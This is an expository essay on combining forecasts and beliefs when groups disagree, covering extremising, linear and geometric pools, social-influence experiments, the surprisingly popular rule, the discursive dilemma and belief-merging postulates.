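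The usual remedy is extremising, which means pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. The common version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\gamma\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the geometric pool, and $\gamma=n$ gives the multiplicative pool without a correction for the starting point. For the engineers, $\gamma=1.5$ would lower the pooled forecast from 23% to 14%.

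No single value of $\gamma$ is right for every group. The two dinner hosts each knew a different fact, and each put the chance that their friend would come at 70%. If they started from 50% and their facts are independent, the right answer is 84%, which requires $\gamma=2$. If they had both heard the same fact, the right answer would be 70%, which requires $\gamma=1$. Tammet and colleagues show that the right value also depends on how people report their forecasts. If two forecasters have independent evidence but both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of $k$, the right value is $2/k$.

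Sometimes no amount of extremising gives the right answer. In an example from Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, a hypothesis and two alternatives to it each have a probability of one third. One expert learns that one alternative is false, and another expert learns that the other is. Each now gives the hypothesis a probability of 50%, although their combined information proves it. Extremising leaves the pooled forecast at 50%. Showing the experts each other's answers and asking again may not work either, because their new answers depend on how much they think their information overlaps. If they think it overlaps completely, they stay at 50%.

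The argument for extremising depends on forecasters having separate pieces of evidence to combine, so it doesn't apply when they interpret the same evidence through rival models. Suppose Asha and Bram had both said 80% after reading the same report, and that one of their models is right. The chance is then 80% whichever model it is. Their agreement makes that figure more robust but not higher, whereas extremising with $\gamma=2$ would raise it to 94%.

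When rivals disagree, extremising is worse, because it turns their disagreement into a confident forecast. With Bram at 90%, it lowers the geometric pool from 23% to 8%, but if Bram had said 99.5%, it would raise the pool from 59% to 67%. The direction depends on a distinction so fine that it is hard to see how inspecting one bridge could justify it.

### Which pool scores best?

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the bridge stays open, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools score 0.21, 0.05 and 0.01. If it closes, they score 0.30, 0.59 and 0.84. Over many similar cases, the pool nearest to the actual frequency has the best average score. For bridges with forecasts like these, the linear pool does better than the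 geometric pool if more than about 34% of them close.

Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasters, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools all exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. The three rules therefore give the same yes-or-no predictions, and counting correct predictions can't distinguish them. The choice of rule can matter at other thresholds. A council that would start repairs at a 10% risk of closure would act on the linear or geometric pool but not on the multiplicative one.

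*Two Reasons* and another 2014 study of forecasting tournaments, both cited by Tammet and colleagues, found that extremising the average log-odds improved scores. Tournament participants do their own research, so they plausibly hold different evidence, and extremising is meant for such groups.

Unlike earlier comparisons, the newest one found little difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds with equal weights. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled forecasts from 70 AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark of open questions scored once the outcomes are known. They sorted the systems into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, then tested whether pairs of weaker systems could match the best system in their group. Across 1,121 pairs, averaging probabilities matched or beat the best system for 6.2% of pairs and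 averaging log-odds for 4.6%, but averaging log-odds came within 5% of the best score slightly more often (33% of pairs against 31%).

Learning the weights made a much bigger difference. Peng and colleagues split each group's questions at random into two halves, fitted the weights on one half and scored the pools on the other. The learned linear pool matched or beat the best system for 28% of pairs, against 7.5% for the learned log-odds pool. The learned linear weights don't have to add up to 1, so this pool can scale every forecast down, whereas the log-odds pool can only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. Part of the linear pool's lead may therefore come from correcting a general bias toward yes, although Peng and colleagues found in a control experiment that recalibrating the individual systems could not generally explain the gains.

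This evidence doesn't settle the case of a divided group, because a score averaged over thousands of questions mostly reflects ordinary disagreement and gives little information about the few questions on which forecasters hold rival models.

The linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores, which is the probability version of the identity for squared error. Elkin and Pettigrew show that no other rule guarantees this. If the bridge closes, Asha scores 0.98 and Bram 0.01, an average of 0.495. The linear pool does better than that average, at 0.30, while the geometric pool does worse, at 0.59.

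### Lost independence

Averaging can also make events dependent when every forecaster thinks they are independent. In an example from Hill (2026), *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, Laura and Ray forecast a labour event and a real-estate event. Laura gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and Ray gives them 10% and 90%. Both put the chance that both events happen at 9%, the product of their two figures, so both think the events are independent. The equal-weight linear pool gives each event 50% but still gives the pair 9%, where independence would require 25%. If the labour event happens, the pool's probability for the real-estate event drops from 50% to 18%, although neither Laura nor Ray would change their own forecast for it.

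Elkin and Pettigrew report that linearly pooling two people's forecasts nearly always loses their shared judgement that two events are independent. The judgement survives only if one person has all the weight or both agree on the probability of one of the events. Treating the events as independent after pooling can cost money. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about the weather but agree that the two are unrelated. They pool linearly but still treat the coin and the weather as independent. A bookmaker buys four bets from them, one on each combination of coin and weather, each paying $1,000 if it wins. He pays the pooled price for two of them and the price that independence implies for the other two, $947.50 in total. One of the bets must win, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. They lose because they use two sets of prices at once. The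 linear pool alone is a consistent set of probabilities, and nobody could exploit it in this way.

In defence of linear pooling, Dietrich and List point out that no geometric or multiplicative pool preserves every independence judgement a group shares either, unless it copies one person's forecast. The geometric pool does preserve the one Laura and Ray share. Dietrich and List also doubt that a group should preserve accidental independence, which has no basis in how the events are causally connected. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, accept that linear pooling loses independence but argue that it still handles evidence appropriately.

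If Laura and Ray hold rival models, the dependence is correct, because the first event is evidence about whom to trust. Suppose one of them is right and each is equally likely to be. Laura gave the labour event a 90% chance and Ray gave it 10%, so when it happens, the probability that Laura is right rises to 90%. The real-estate event then has a chance of $0.9\times10\%+0.1\times90\%=18\%$, as in the pool. Of the options in Elkin and Pettigrew's survey, only keeping everyone's probabilities side by side, without pooling them, preserves independence in every case.

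### Pooling before or after new evidence

The linear pool also gives different answers depending on when evidence arrives. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are at the races, wondering whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that she won yesterday (say 90%), and Fang thinks it very unlikely (say 10%). Suppose that if she won yesterday, Daniel would give her an 80% chance today and Fang 20%. They then read in the newspaper that she won yesterday.

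If they update separately and then average, they get 50%. If they average first and then update the pooled probabilities, they get $0.9\times80\%+0.1\times20\%=74\%$. Someone who controls when the group hears the news could choose between the two results. Madansky proved that the only linear pools that always avoid this are those that copy one person. The geometric pool gives 50% in either order. New evidence multiplies everyone's probability for an outcome by the same factor, and the weighted product is multiplied by that factor too because the weights add up to 1.

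The reply is that the weights ought to change. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa worked out how in 1968. If $\lambda$ is Daniel's weight before the news, and $P(E)$ and $Q(E)$ are the probabilities that Daniel and Fang gave to what they have now learned, his new weight is

$$\lambda'=\frac{\lambda P(E)}{\lambda P(E)+(1-\lambda)Q(E)}$$

which is 0.9 here. Averaging the updated forecasts with this weight gives 74% as well, so the order no longer matters. Daniel has just made a much better prediction than Fang, and it seems right that he should count for more. The geometric pool is consistent because it keeps trusting them equally, and that is a drawback for anyone trying to find out which of two rival models is better.

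### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Defenders of linear pooling also argue that every other rule can overrule a group whose members all agree. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan both put the chance of a dry day at 50%. Rodrigo gives heavy rain one sixth and light rain one third, and Stefan gives the reverse. A geometric pool over the three outcomes puts the chance of a dry day at 51.5%. A ticket that pays £100 on a dry day is worth £50 to each of them, but a group using the pooled probabilities would buy it for £51. If everyone values the outcomes in the same way and expects option A to be better than option B, the linear pool also ranks A above B. A theorem by Philippe Mongin shows that no other rule that produces a single set of probabilities can guarantee this.

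The guarantee no longer holds when people want different things. Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper likes documentaries and is 75% sure it is one. Kamal likes heist films and is 75% sure it is a heist film. Each would gain 3 from the film he likes and lose 5 from the other, so each expects to gain 1 by going. Their linear pool gives each kind of film a 50% probability. With that probability, going has an expected loss of 1 whether they use Jasper's tastes, Kamal's or a mixture, so the group stays at home.

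## Can a divided crowd still find a factual answer?

Jasper and Kamal like different kinds of film, but whether *Ocean* is a documentary is a question of fact, which they could settle by asking somebody who has seen it. A pooling rule can't do this, because it takes everyone's answer as it stands. When a question has an objective answer, people in a divided group can also look at each other's answers, or argue about them, and then answer again. A pollster can also ask each person to predict what everybody else will say, and use the predictions to work out which camp to believe.

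### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a mild form of influence, in which people see each other's numbers but never speak. In Zurich, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six questions five times each. The questions were about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006 (198). Students earned money for any estimate within 40% of the truth, so agreeing with others brought no reward in itself. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, all 12 estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

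In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, participants hardly changed their estimates when they couldn't see anyone else's. When they could, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's pooled answer got slightly closer to the truth at most. Lorenz and colleagues also scored how central the truth was among the 12 estimates, from 0 if everyone had erred in the same direction to 6 if the truth lay in the middle. Seeing other people's estimates lowered this score by about one point.

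They concluded that influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, but it made the range of answers less informative without making the pooled answer worse. As with the bridge, a crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance. If the variance shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must shrink too. So the participants became more accurate on average, and a pollster who pooled their final answers would have been no less accurate. But a minister who consults 12 advisers and treats the range of their answers as a guide to uncertainty would be misled. Once the advisers have compared notes, the range is too narrow and may not contain the truth, and the minister can no longer tell whether they started out as one camp or two.

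### Who changes their mind

Whether an exchange of estimates improves the average depends on who moves. Suppose each person sees the group's mean $m$ and moves a fraction $s_i$ of the way towards it. The new estimate is $x_i + s_i(m-x_i)$, and the new mean is

$$m' = m-\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,x_i).$$

The covariance is positive if people with high estimates move by larger fractions than people with low ones. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the mean doesn't change, however much the estimates converge.

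For example, five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 3. They answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the mean is 6. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the answers become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the mean is still 6. If the two people nearest the truth move only a quarter of the way and the two furthest from it move three-quarters, the answers become 3, 4.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, and the mean falls to 5.4. If those fractions are swapped, the mean rises to 6.6.

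Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate if everyone has the same number of contacts, because people with accurate estimates tend to revise them less. If a few people have far more contacts than the rest, the result depends on how accurate those few are, since everybody else moves towards them. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes pooling estimates in a way that takes account of how much each person revises, instead of counting every member equally as Galton did.

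People who only ever move towards their group's mean can't end up outside the range of their starting estimates. The four builders who answered between 78 and 82 days will never reach 20 this way. Correcting a shared bias takes outside information, which is sometimes available. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, relied on people's regular tendency to underestimate large numbers. In an earlier set of questions, the logarithm of the median guess was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so if the true figure is 1,000,000, the median guess is about 250,000. They asked 216 students 36 questions, showed them some of their group's estimates, and let them answer again. The group's accuracy improved most when the students saw estimates close to a corrected median, somewhat higher than the real one. This correction was possible because the researchers knew the direction of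 the error from other questions. There is usually no such record for a new question on which two camps disagree.

### Arguing in groups of five

Exchanging numbers is a poor imitation of discussion, which also lets people exchange reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested discussion on an audience of 5,180 at a public event. The speaker asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave everyone 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

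Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers, which involve only 20 people, had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. One or two group answers were no better than the independent answers of five or ten people. Averaging five of the private estimates that people wrote down after the discussion, each from a different group, was also more accurate than averaging every first answer in the auditorium.

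With 1,400 independent answers, most of the remaining error is shared bias. Discussion reduced this bias, since the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first estimates. Answering a second time explains very little of the improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, the second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups also didn't seem to be applying a simple rule. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven such rules, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the real groups outperformed all of them. In a follow-up laboratory study, 100 participants rated how much different procedures had contributed to their group's answer. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" received the highest rating, 7.7 out of 10.

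The discussions also brought answers closer together within each group but moved the groups' averages further apart. An audience that started with no camps therefore ended with hundreds of small ones, each with its own answer. When polling people after they have talked, it is better to sample one person from each conversation, because a second person from the same group adds little information. Doing so in this experiment reduced the error by a further 26%.

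However, nobody in the audience had a stake in the height of the Eiffel Tower, and people were grouped by a code on the answer sheet. The results are encouraging for people who simply don't know the answer, but they don't show that discussion would help two groups who arrive with rival convictions.

### Groups from one political party

Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked questions on which people take sides, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama or how the number of undocumented immigrants had changed in ten years. They placed participants in groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and let them revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual answers became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' answers drew closer although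 neither party had seen the other's. Theories of polarisation predict instead that such groups will amplify their own bias.

Convergence within a party makes individuals more accurate on average even if the party's mean doesn't move, as in the Zurich experiment. The more informative result is therefore that the parties drew closer to each other. The covariance formula suggests this could happen if the worst-informed Republicans and the worst-informed Democrats revise most, because both parties' means would then move towards the truth and therefore towards each other. But this requires each party to have some members who are nearly right and members who want to be right. Becker pointed out that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently.

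Mixed groups can improve as well. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, described an experiment in which 2,400 Republicans and Democrats interpreted data on Arctic sea ice. At first, nearly 40% of the Republicans and 26% of the Democrats misread the data as showing that the ice was increasing. After participants exchanged views in anonymous networks, 88% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats interpreted the data correctly. This was a favourable case, because everyone saw the same data and the data contained the correct answer.

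### When influence helps and when it hurts

These results seem to conflict with those from Zurich. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such findings by re-analysing four experiments, including that of Lorenz and colleagues. The data cover 2,885 people in 99 groups who worked on 54 estimation tasks. Their model writes the group's final answer as

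$$\omega\,x_1+(1-\omega)\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the first estimates, $x_1$ is the estimate of one influential person picked at random, and $\omega$ is that person's extra influence.

Giving extra weight to a random person can improve a group's answer if a few people have made enormous errors. When the Zurich students first estimated the number of murders, their mean was 838 and their median 170, against a true figure of 198. If the influential person gives a typical answer of 170 and $\omega$ is one third, the group's answer is $170/3+2\times838/3\approx615$, which is still poor but much better than 838. Extreme guessers are rare, so the influential person is unlikely to be one.

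The four experiments fit this account. On most tasks, the first estimates had a long upper tail, and groups made smaller errors when influence was more concentrated. On tasks where the estimates were closer to a normal curve, groups did better when everyone had a similar influence. This qualifies the conclusion in *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) that reducing the dominance of central people is the most reliable way to make crowds more accurate.

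Some of the apparent benefit of influence may come from comparing it with a bad pooled answer. A median of the first estimates would have removed the effect of the enormous errors without any contact. That doesn't explain all of the benefit, since the discussion groups of Navajas and colleagues did better than their own medians. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) uses the geometric mean, which also resists long upper tails, as the pooled answer in its model. In that model, influence helps only if the pooled answer starts far from the truth, and makes the result worse in most other cases.

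### The surprisingly popular answer

A discussion takes time, and a confident majority may talk the people who know better out of their answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a rule for finding a correct minority from one round of private answers. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people answer yes because it is the state's largest and most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

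The rule has four steps:

1. Ask everyone for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of people will answer yes.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose that 60% answer yes and 40% answer no. The people who answer yes can't see why many would disagree, so they predict that 78% will answer yes. The people who answer no know how tempting Philadelphia is but expect some others to know better, so they predict 66%. The average prediction for yes is $0.6\times78\%+0.4\times66\%\approx73\%$, which leaves 27% for no. No actually got 40%, more than predicted, so the rule chooses no, which is correct.

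These figures follow from a few simple beliefs. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that Philadelphia is or isn't the capital. They all know that 90% of people would answer yes if it were, and 60% if it weren't. Someone inclined to answer yes should put the chance that it is the capital at $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$, and predict that $0.6\times90\%+0.4\times60\%=78\%$ of people will answer yes. Someone inclined to answer no should put the chance at $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=20\%$, and predict 66%. Every prediction lies between 60% and 90% because nobody is certain whether Philadelphia is the capital. It isn't, so 60% of people answer yes, which is less than the average prediction.

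The rule therefore finds the correct answer, in a large enough group, if two conditions hold. People have to know roughly how the vote would divide if each possible answer were true, and the correct answer must get more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. An answer can meet the second condition without a majority. Here "no" gets 40% of the votes when it is true, and would get only 10% if it were false. The rule can also pick the majority answer, as it does with Columbia, which most people correctly think is the capital of South Carolina.

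Prelec and his colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and the prices of works of art. Across the 490 questions, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues (2020) tried it on football and basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections before they took place. It did slightly better than other ways of pooling when they restricted it to people who had shown expertise on an objective test. The much smaller advantage makes sense, since nobody in the crowd already knows the result of a future event, as some people do with a fact like a state capital.

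The rule fails when people's predictions are inaccurate enough. In the illustration, if those who answered no had believed that more than about 67% of people would agree with them, the average prediction for no would have risen above 40% and the rule would have chosen yes. This could realistically happen, because most people in the study of word meanings by Marti and colleagues overestimated how often others would agree with them. The rule also takes no account of the size of a majority. If 97% of doctors reject a remedy but the average prediction was that 99% would, the rule chooses the remedy.

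When a group has two camps, the rule's success depends on whether each camp knows about the other. It works well if one camp knows the popular mistake and the other has no idea that anyone disagrees. The disagreement about interest rates may be like this. Economists probably know that many households expect a rate rise to push up inflation, while few households may know that economists expect the opposite. In a survey of both, the economists' answer could well be surprisingly popular. But if all builders know that their trade is divided 60–40 over bridges like the damaged one, they will all predict a 60–40 vote, so neither answer will be surprisingly popular and the rule will give no guidance. The same happens with partisan questions if people would vote with their party whatever the facts were.

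### Camps that push each other away

All of these methods assume that people don't react against each other's opinions. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, study what happens in a signed network, where people repeatedly average each other's opinions but can give an opponent a negative weight. In the simplest case, two people hold opinions on a scale from strongly against (negative) to strongly in favour (positive), and in each round they keep 80% of their own opinion and subtract 20% of the other's. If the truth is 10 and they start at 12 and 8, they move to 8 and 4 after one round and eventually settle at 2 and −2. They still differ by 4, but their average has fallen from 10 to 0. Razaq and Altafini show that two hostile camps will typically miss the truth like this, even if their initial opinions were right on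 average. The variance can still fall, making each camp surer of its wrong position. The one-party experiment couldn't show how often real camps behave this way, because its participants never saw their opponents' answers.

### Reading a split among independent advisers

A split can also arise without camps. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) models a person who puts the same yes-or-no question to several AI systems. The advisers are independent, and each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. A panel is visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but 61% of panels are visibly split. As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If $p$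 is at least 80%, the correct majority is always more probable than the split. If $p$ is 70%, the split becomes more probable once there are 14 advisers. The threshold is 80% because each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the chance of no visible split by roughly $p$, and these factors are equal when $p$ is 80%.

In this model, the odds that the majority is right are $p/(1-p)$ raised to the power of its margin, so with $p=70\%$ an 8–6 majority is right about 84% of the time. But advisers who are each right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, split exactly as often as advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The user sees the same votes in both cases, but in the first case the majority is probably wrong. Real AI systems also share training data and make similar mistakes, so even a unanimous panel can be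 wrong more often than the model implies.

The same formula applies to the ten builders, since the six optimists also outnumber the four pessimists by two. If each builder judged the foundations independently and was right 70% of the time, the larger camp would be right about 84% of the time. If the six all relied on one inspection report and the four on another equally good one, there would be only two independent opinions, and the larger camp's chance of being right would be 50%. The ten answers would be the same in both cases. The repair can't take both 20 days and 80, so at least one camp must be wrong, and if it takes 50 days, both are. To decide between the camps, we would need to know where the builders got their views or how accurate they had been on earlier bridges, or we would need to inspect the foundations.

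## Can conflicting beliefs about linked questions be merged?

The builders answered a single question, so any number of days would at least have made sense as the panel's answer. When a panel answers several linked questions, its pooled answers can contradict each other. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP for some future year. All three accept that GDP is productivity times employment, and each expert's estimates satisfy that equation.

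| | Productivity (€ thousand) | Employment (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3016 |

The median productivity and employment estimates imply a GDP of 2756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is 2900 billion. Expert 3 is in the middle on both factors but has the lowest GDP estimate, because each of the others makes up for a low figure on one factor with a high one on the other. The means don't match either, since they imply 3090 billion and the mean GDP estimate is 3016 billion. The gap of 74 billion is the size of the covariance between the productivity and employment estimates, which is negative because the experts who expect higher productivity also expect fewer workers.

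Two camps are enough to make a panel's means inconsistent. Suppose half of a panel expects 20 million workers to produce €100,000 each, and the other half expects 40 million to produce €50,000 each. Everybody expects a GDP of €2,000 billion, but multiplying mean employment by mean productivity gives €2,250 billion. The median is safer because, if more than half of the panel hold identical views, it matches those views on every question. An odd-numbered panel's medians can therefore be inconsistent only if its members hold at least three different views.

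Majority voting can also turn consistent individual judgements into an inconsistent group judgement, a problem called the discursive dilemma. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts vote on three propositions about the year 2050: that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration, that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and that it will be free of ice. Expert 1 accepts all three. Expert 2 expects the high concentration but denies that it would melt the ice, so he or she expects ice to remain. Expert 3 accepts the link but expects neither the high concentration nor an ice-free ocean. By two votes to one, the panel accepts the first two propositions but rejects the third, even though it follows from them.

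### Six conditions that clash

Dietrich and List prove that no clever voting rule can avoid the problem without some sacrifice. They start from six conditions that a good rule might meet:

- Universality: the rule accepts any combination of views, as long as each person's view is consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's view is consistent too.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which view.
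- Pairwise neutrality: if the group divides between two views, the rule favours neither because of its content. If one view wins when certain people support it against the rest, the other would win with the same supporters.
- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's view, the group's view stays the same.

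No rule meets all six conditions if three or more answers can be inconsistent together even though any two of them are consistent. Productivity, employment and GDP are linked this way, since any two of the figures are compatible but together determine the third.

The median and the majority vote violate collective rationality. Averaging violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. If one person says 10 and another says 20, the average is 15, but if the first person then adopts 15, the average rises to 17.5. Dietrich and List consider the first four conditions hard to drop and the last two more open to dispute. It isn't obvious, for instance, why a group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment.

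A premise-based rule gives up independence. The group picks some questions as basic, takes the median on those, and works out the rest. With productivity and employment as the basic questions, the panel's GDP estimate is €2756 billion. With employment and GDP, it is €2900 billion, and the productivity estimate rises from €106,000 to about €111,500. Choosing the basic questions is easy when some variables clearly depend on others, but Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear criterion for a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

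Dropping independence also gives experts a reason to misreport their beliefs. Dietrich and List prove that any universal rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy both independence and reinforcement monotonicity. For example, Expert 1 believes that GDP will be 2900 billion, but the premise-based rule gives 2756 billion. By claiming to expect 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, Expert 1 would raise the panel's median employment forecast to 27.4 million and its GDP forecast to about 2900 billion.

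Another option is to give up universality and use the median only for panels whose members can be ranked so that each one's answers are at least as high as the next one's on every question. The same member then gives the median answer to every question, and that member's answers are consistent. Experts who differ only in their general optimism meet this condition. Experts 1 and 2 don't, because one expects a few highly productive workers and the other expects many workers with lower productivity.

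In very large panels, the inconsistency can disappear without any of these changes. If the median jury theorem's conditions hold, each median converges to the true answer, and the true answers are consistent with each other. A contradiction that persists in a very large panel is therefore a sign that those conditions fail.

### Merging whole views

Belief merging, a method from artificial intelligence research, pools each person's whole view at once instead of question by question. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017) explain the method in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*. A *possible world* is a complete list of which statements are true and which are false, so three statements give eight worlds. A person's beliefs are the set of worlds that the person has not ruled out. A *constraint*, such as a law or a physical fact, limits which worlds the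 group may choose. A merging operator returns the permitted worlds closest to everybody's beliefs, and there may be more than one such world.

The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of statements on which two worlds differ. If someone's beliefs allow several worlds, the distance is to the nearest one.

Merging beliefs can produce conclusions that no member could reach alone. Suppose one inspector believes that a bridge's deck is worn and that the bridge must close if a pier has moved. A second believes the deck is worn and a pier has moved. A third believes only that the deck is sound. They disagree about the deck, but nobody disputes the other two claims, so the group can conclude that the bridge must close. Averaging the two dinner hosts' probabilities could not combine their information in this way.

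*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes merging operators as seeking compromises. How far they compromise depends on how they combine the distances. Suppose a council of five discusses three statements about a proposed bypass: it will reduce traffic, it will help local shops, and it will pay for itself. Three members believe all three statements (111), and two believe none (000).

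| World | Distance from each supporter | Distance from each opponent | Total | Distances, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two statements true | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| One statement true | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 |

The sum operator picks the world with the smallest total distance, which is 111, the majority's whole view. The GMax operator favours the worst-off member by comparing the largest distances first, then the second largest, and so on. The worst-off member is 3 away from 111 and from 000, but only 2 away from any mixed world. Among the mixed worlds, those with two true statements put fewer people at that distance. GMax therefore returns 110, 101 and 011, meaning that exactly two of the statements are true, which nobody on the council believes.

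These results resemble the median and the mean. Dietrich and List point out that, for a single number, the median minimises the total distance from everyone's answers and the mean minimises the total squared distance. In the council's case, squaring the distances also selects the worlds with two true statements. GMax is even more sensitive to dissent than the mean, because it gives the same result if 99 people hold 111 and one holds 000.

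If a sixth member joins the opponents, all eight worlds have a total distance of 9, so the sum operator returns all of them and the council learns nothing. GMax returns the six mixed worlds and excludes only the two that members believe.

Suppose the three statements must be all true or all false, perhaps because the shops and the toll income both depend entirely on the effect on traffic. Only 111 and 000 are then possible. With the original five members, the sum operator still selects 111, which has a total distance of 6 against 9 for 000. GMax compares 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 for 111 with 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 for 000 and also selects 111. Because the constraint rules out a compromise, GMax adopts the majority's view and ignores the other two members' beliefs, even though it is designed to protect the worst-off member.

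### When compromise is harmful

Whether a compromise that nobody holds is good depends on what the group is merging. *Disjunctive Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) gives the example of physicians who each write a prescription for the same patient. Mixing the prescriptions could harm the patient. But if John wants sushi and a film, and Mary wants risotto and the theatre, sushi followed by the theatre may be a good evening. For cases like the prescriptions, the paper introduces a *disjunction postulate*, which allows the result to include only worlds that at least one member accepts, provided the constraint permits at least one such world. The postulate makes sense if we assume that one of the members is right. GMax with the Hamming distance violates it in the council's case.

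### A result that every member can accept

The standard requirements for merging operators are nine postulates, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez developed and labelled IC0 to IC8 (for "integrity constraints"). Most are modest. For instance, the result must obey the constraint, must depend on what people believe and not on how they word it, and must not favour either of two members. Two of the postulates matter most for divided groups:

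- IC2: if some permitted worlds are acceptable to everybody, the result is exactly those worlds.
- IC6: if the results for two groups overlap, merging the groups must not produce any world outside the overlap.

The sum and GMax operators satisfy all nine conditions, but none of them guarantees that the merged result will be compatible with each member's beliefs, as the example of the two bypass opponents shows.

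*On Consensus in Belief Merging* (Schwind and Marquis, 2018) proposes a *consensus postulate*, which requires the result to be compatible with the beliefs of every member whose beliefs are compatible with the constraint. It is meant for people who are reluctant to change their beliefs and will accept a group's conclusion only if it adds to those beliefs without contradicting them. Each council member allows only one world, either 111 or 000, so the result must include both. The most informative result that satisfies the postulate is "111 or 000", which shows both camps' positions and, unlike GMax, doesn't suggest a mixture.

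Schwind and Marquis prove that no operator can satisfy the consensus postulate together with IC2 and IC6. Their proof uses three people, one who supports the bypass and two who oppose it. The consensus postulate requires the result for the supporter and one opponent to include both 111 and 000. IC2 requires the result for the second opponent alone to be 000. These two results overlap only at 000, so IC6 requires the result for all three people to be 000. But the consensus postulate requires that result to include 111, the supporter's view. IC6 lets one extra person break a tie, while the consensus postulate keeps everyone's view represented however many people are added. An operator that satisfies IC2 also can't satisfy both the consensus postulate and the majority postulate, which says that any subgroup prevails if it is repeated often enough.

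Schwind and Marquis drop IC6 because they consider IC2 essential to merging, but the remaining operators often give very weak results. One returns the whole constraint whenever members disagree, and another returns only that one of the members is right. They trace much of this weakness to IC8, which requires that if a narrower constraint still permits some of the winning worlds, only those worlds can win under it. When members disagree and an operator obeys the consensus postulate, the constraint and IC8, its result can never be stronger than the claim that one of the group's *maximal compatible coalitions* is right. These are sets of members who could all be right together, but not if anyone else were added.

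The council has two such coalitions, the supporters and the opponents, so it gets "111 or 000" at best. If the statements must be all true or all false, this only repeats the constraint. Without the constraint, the result excludes every world in which some statements are true and others false.

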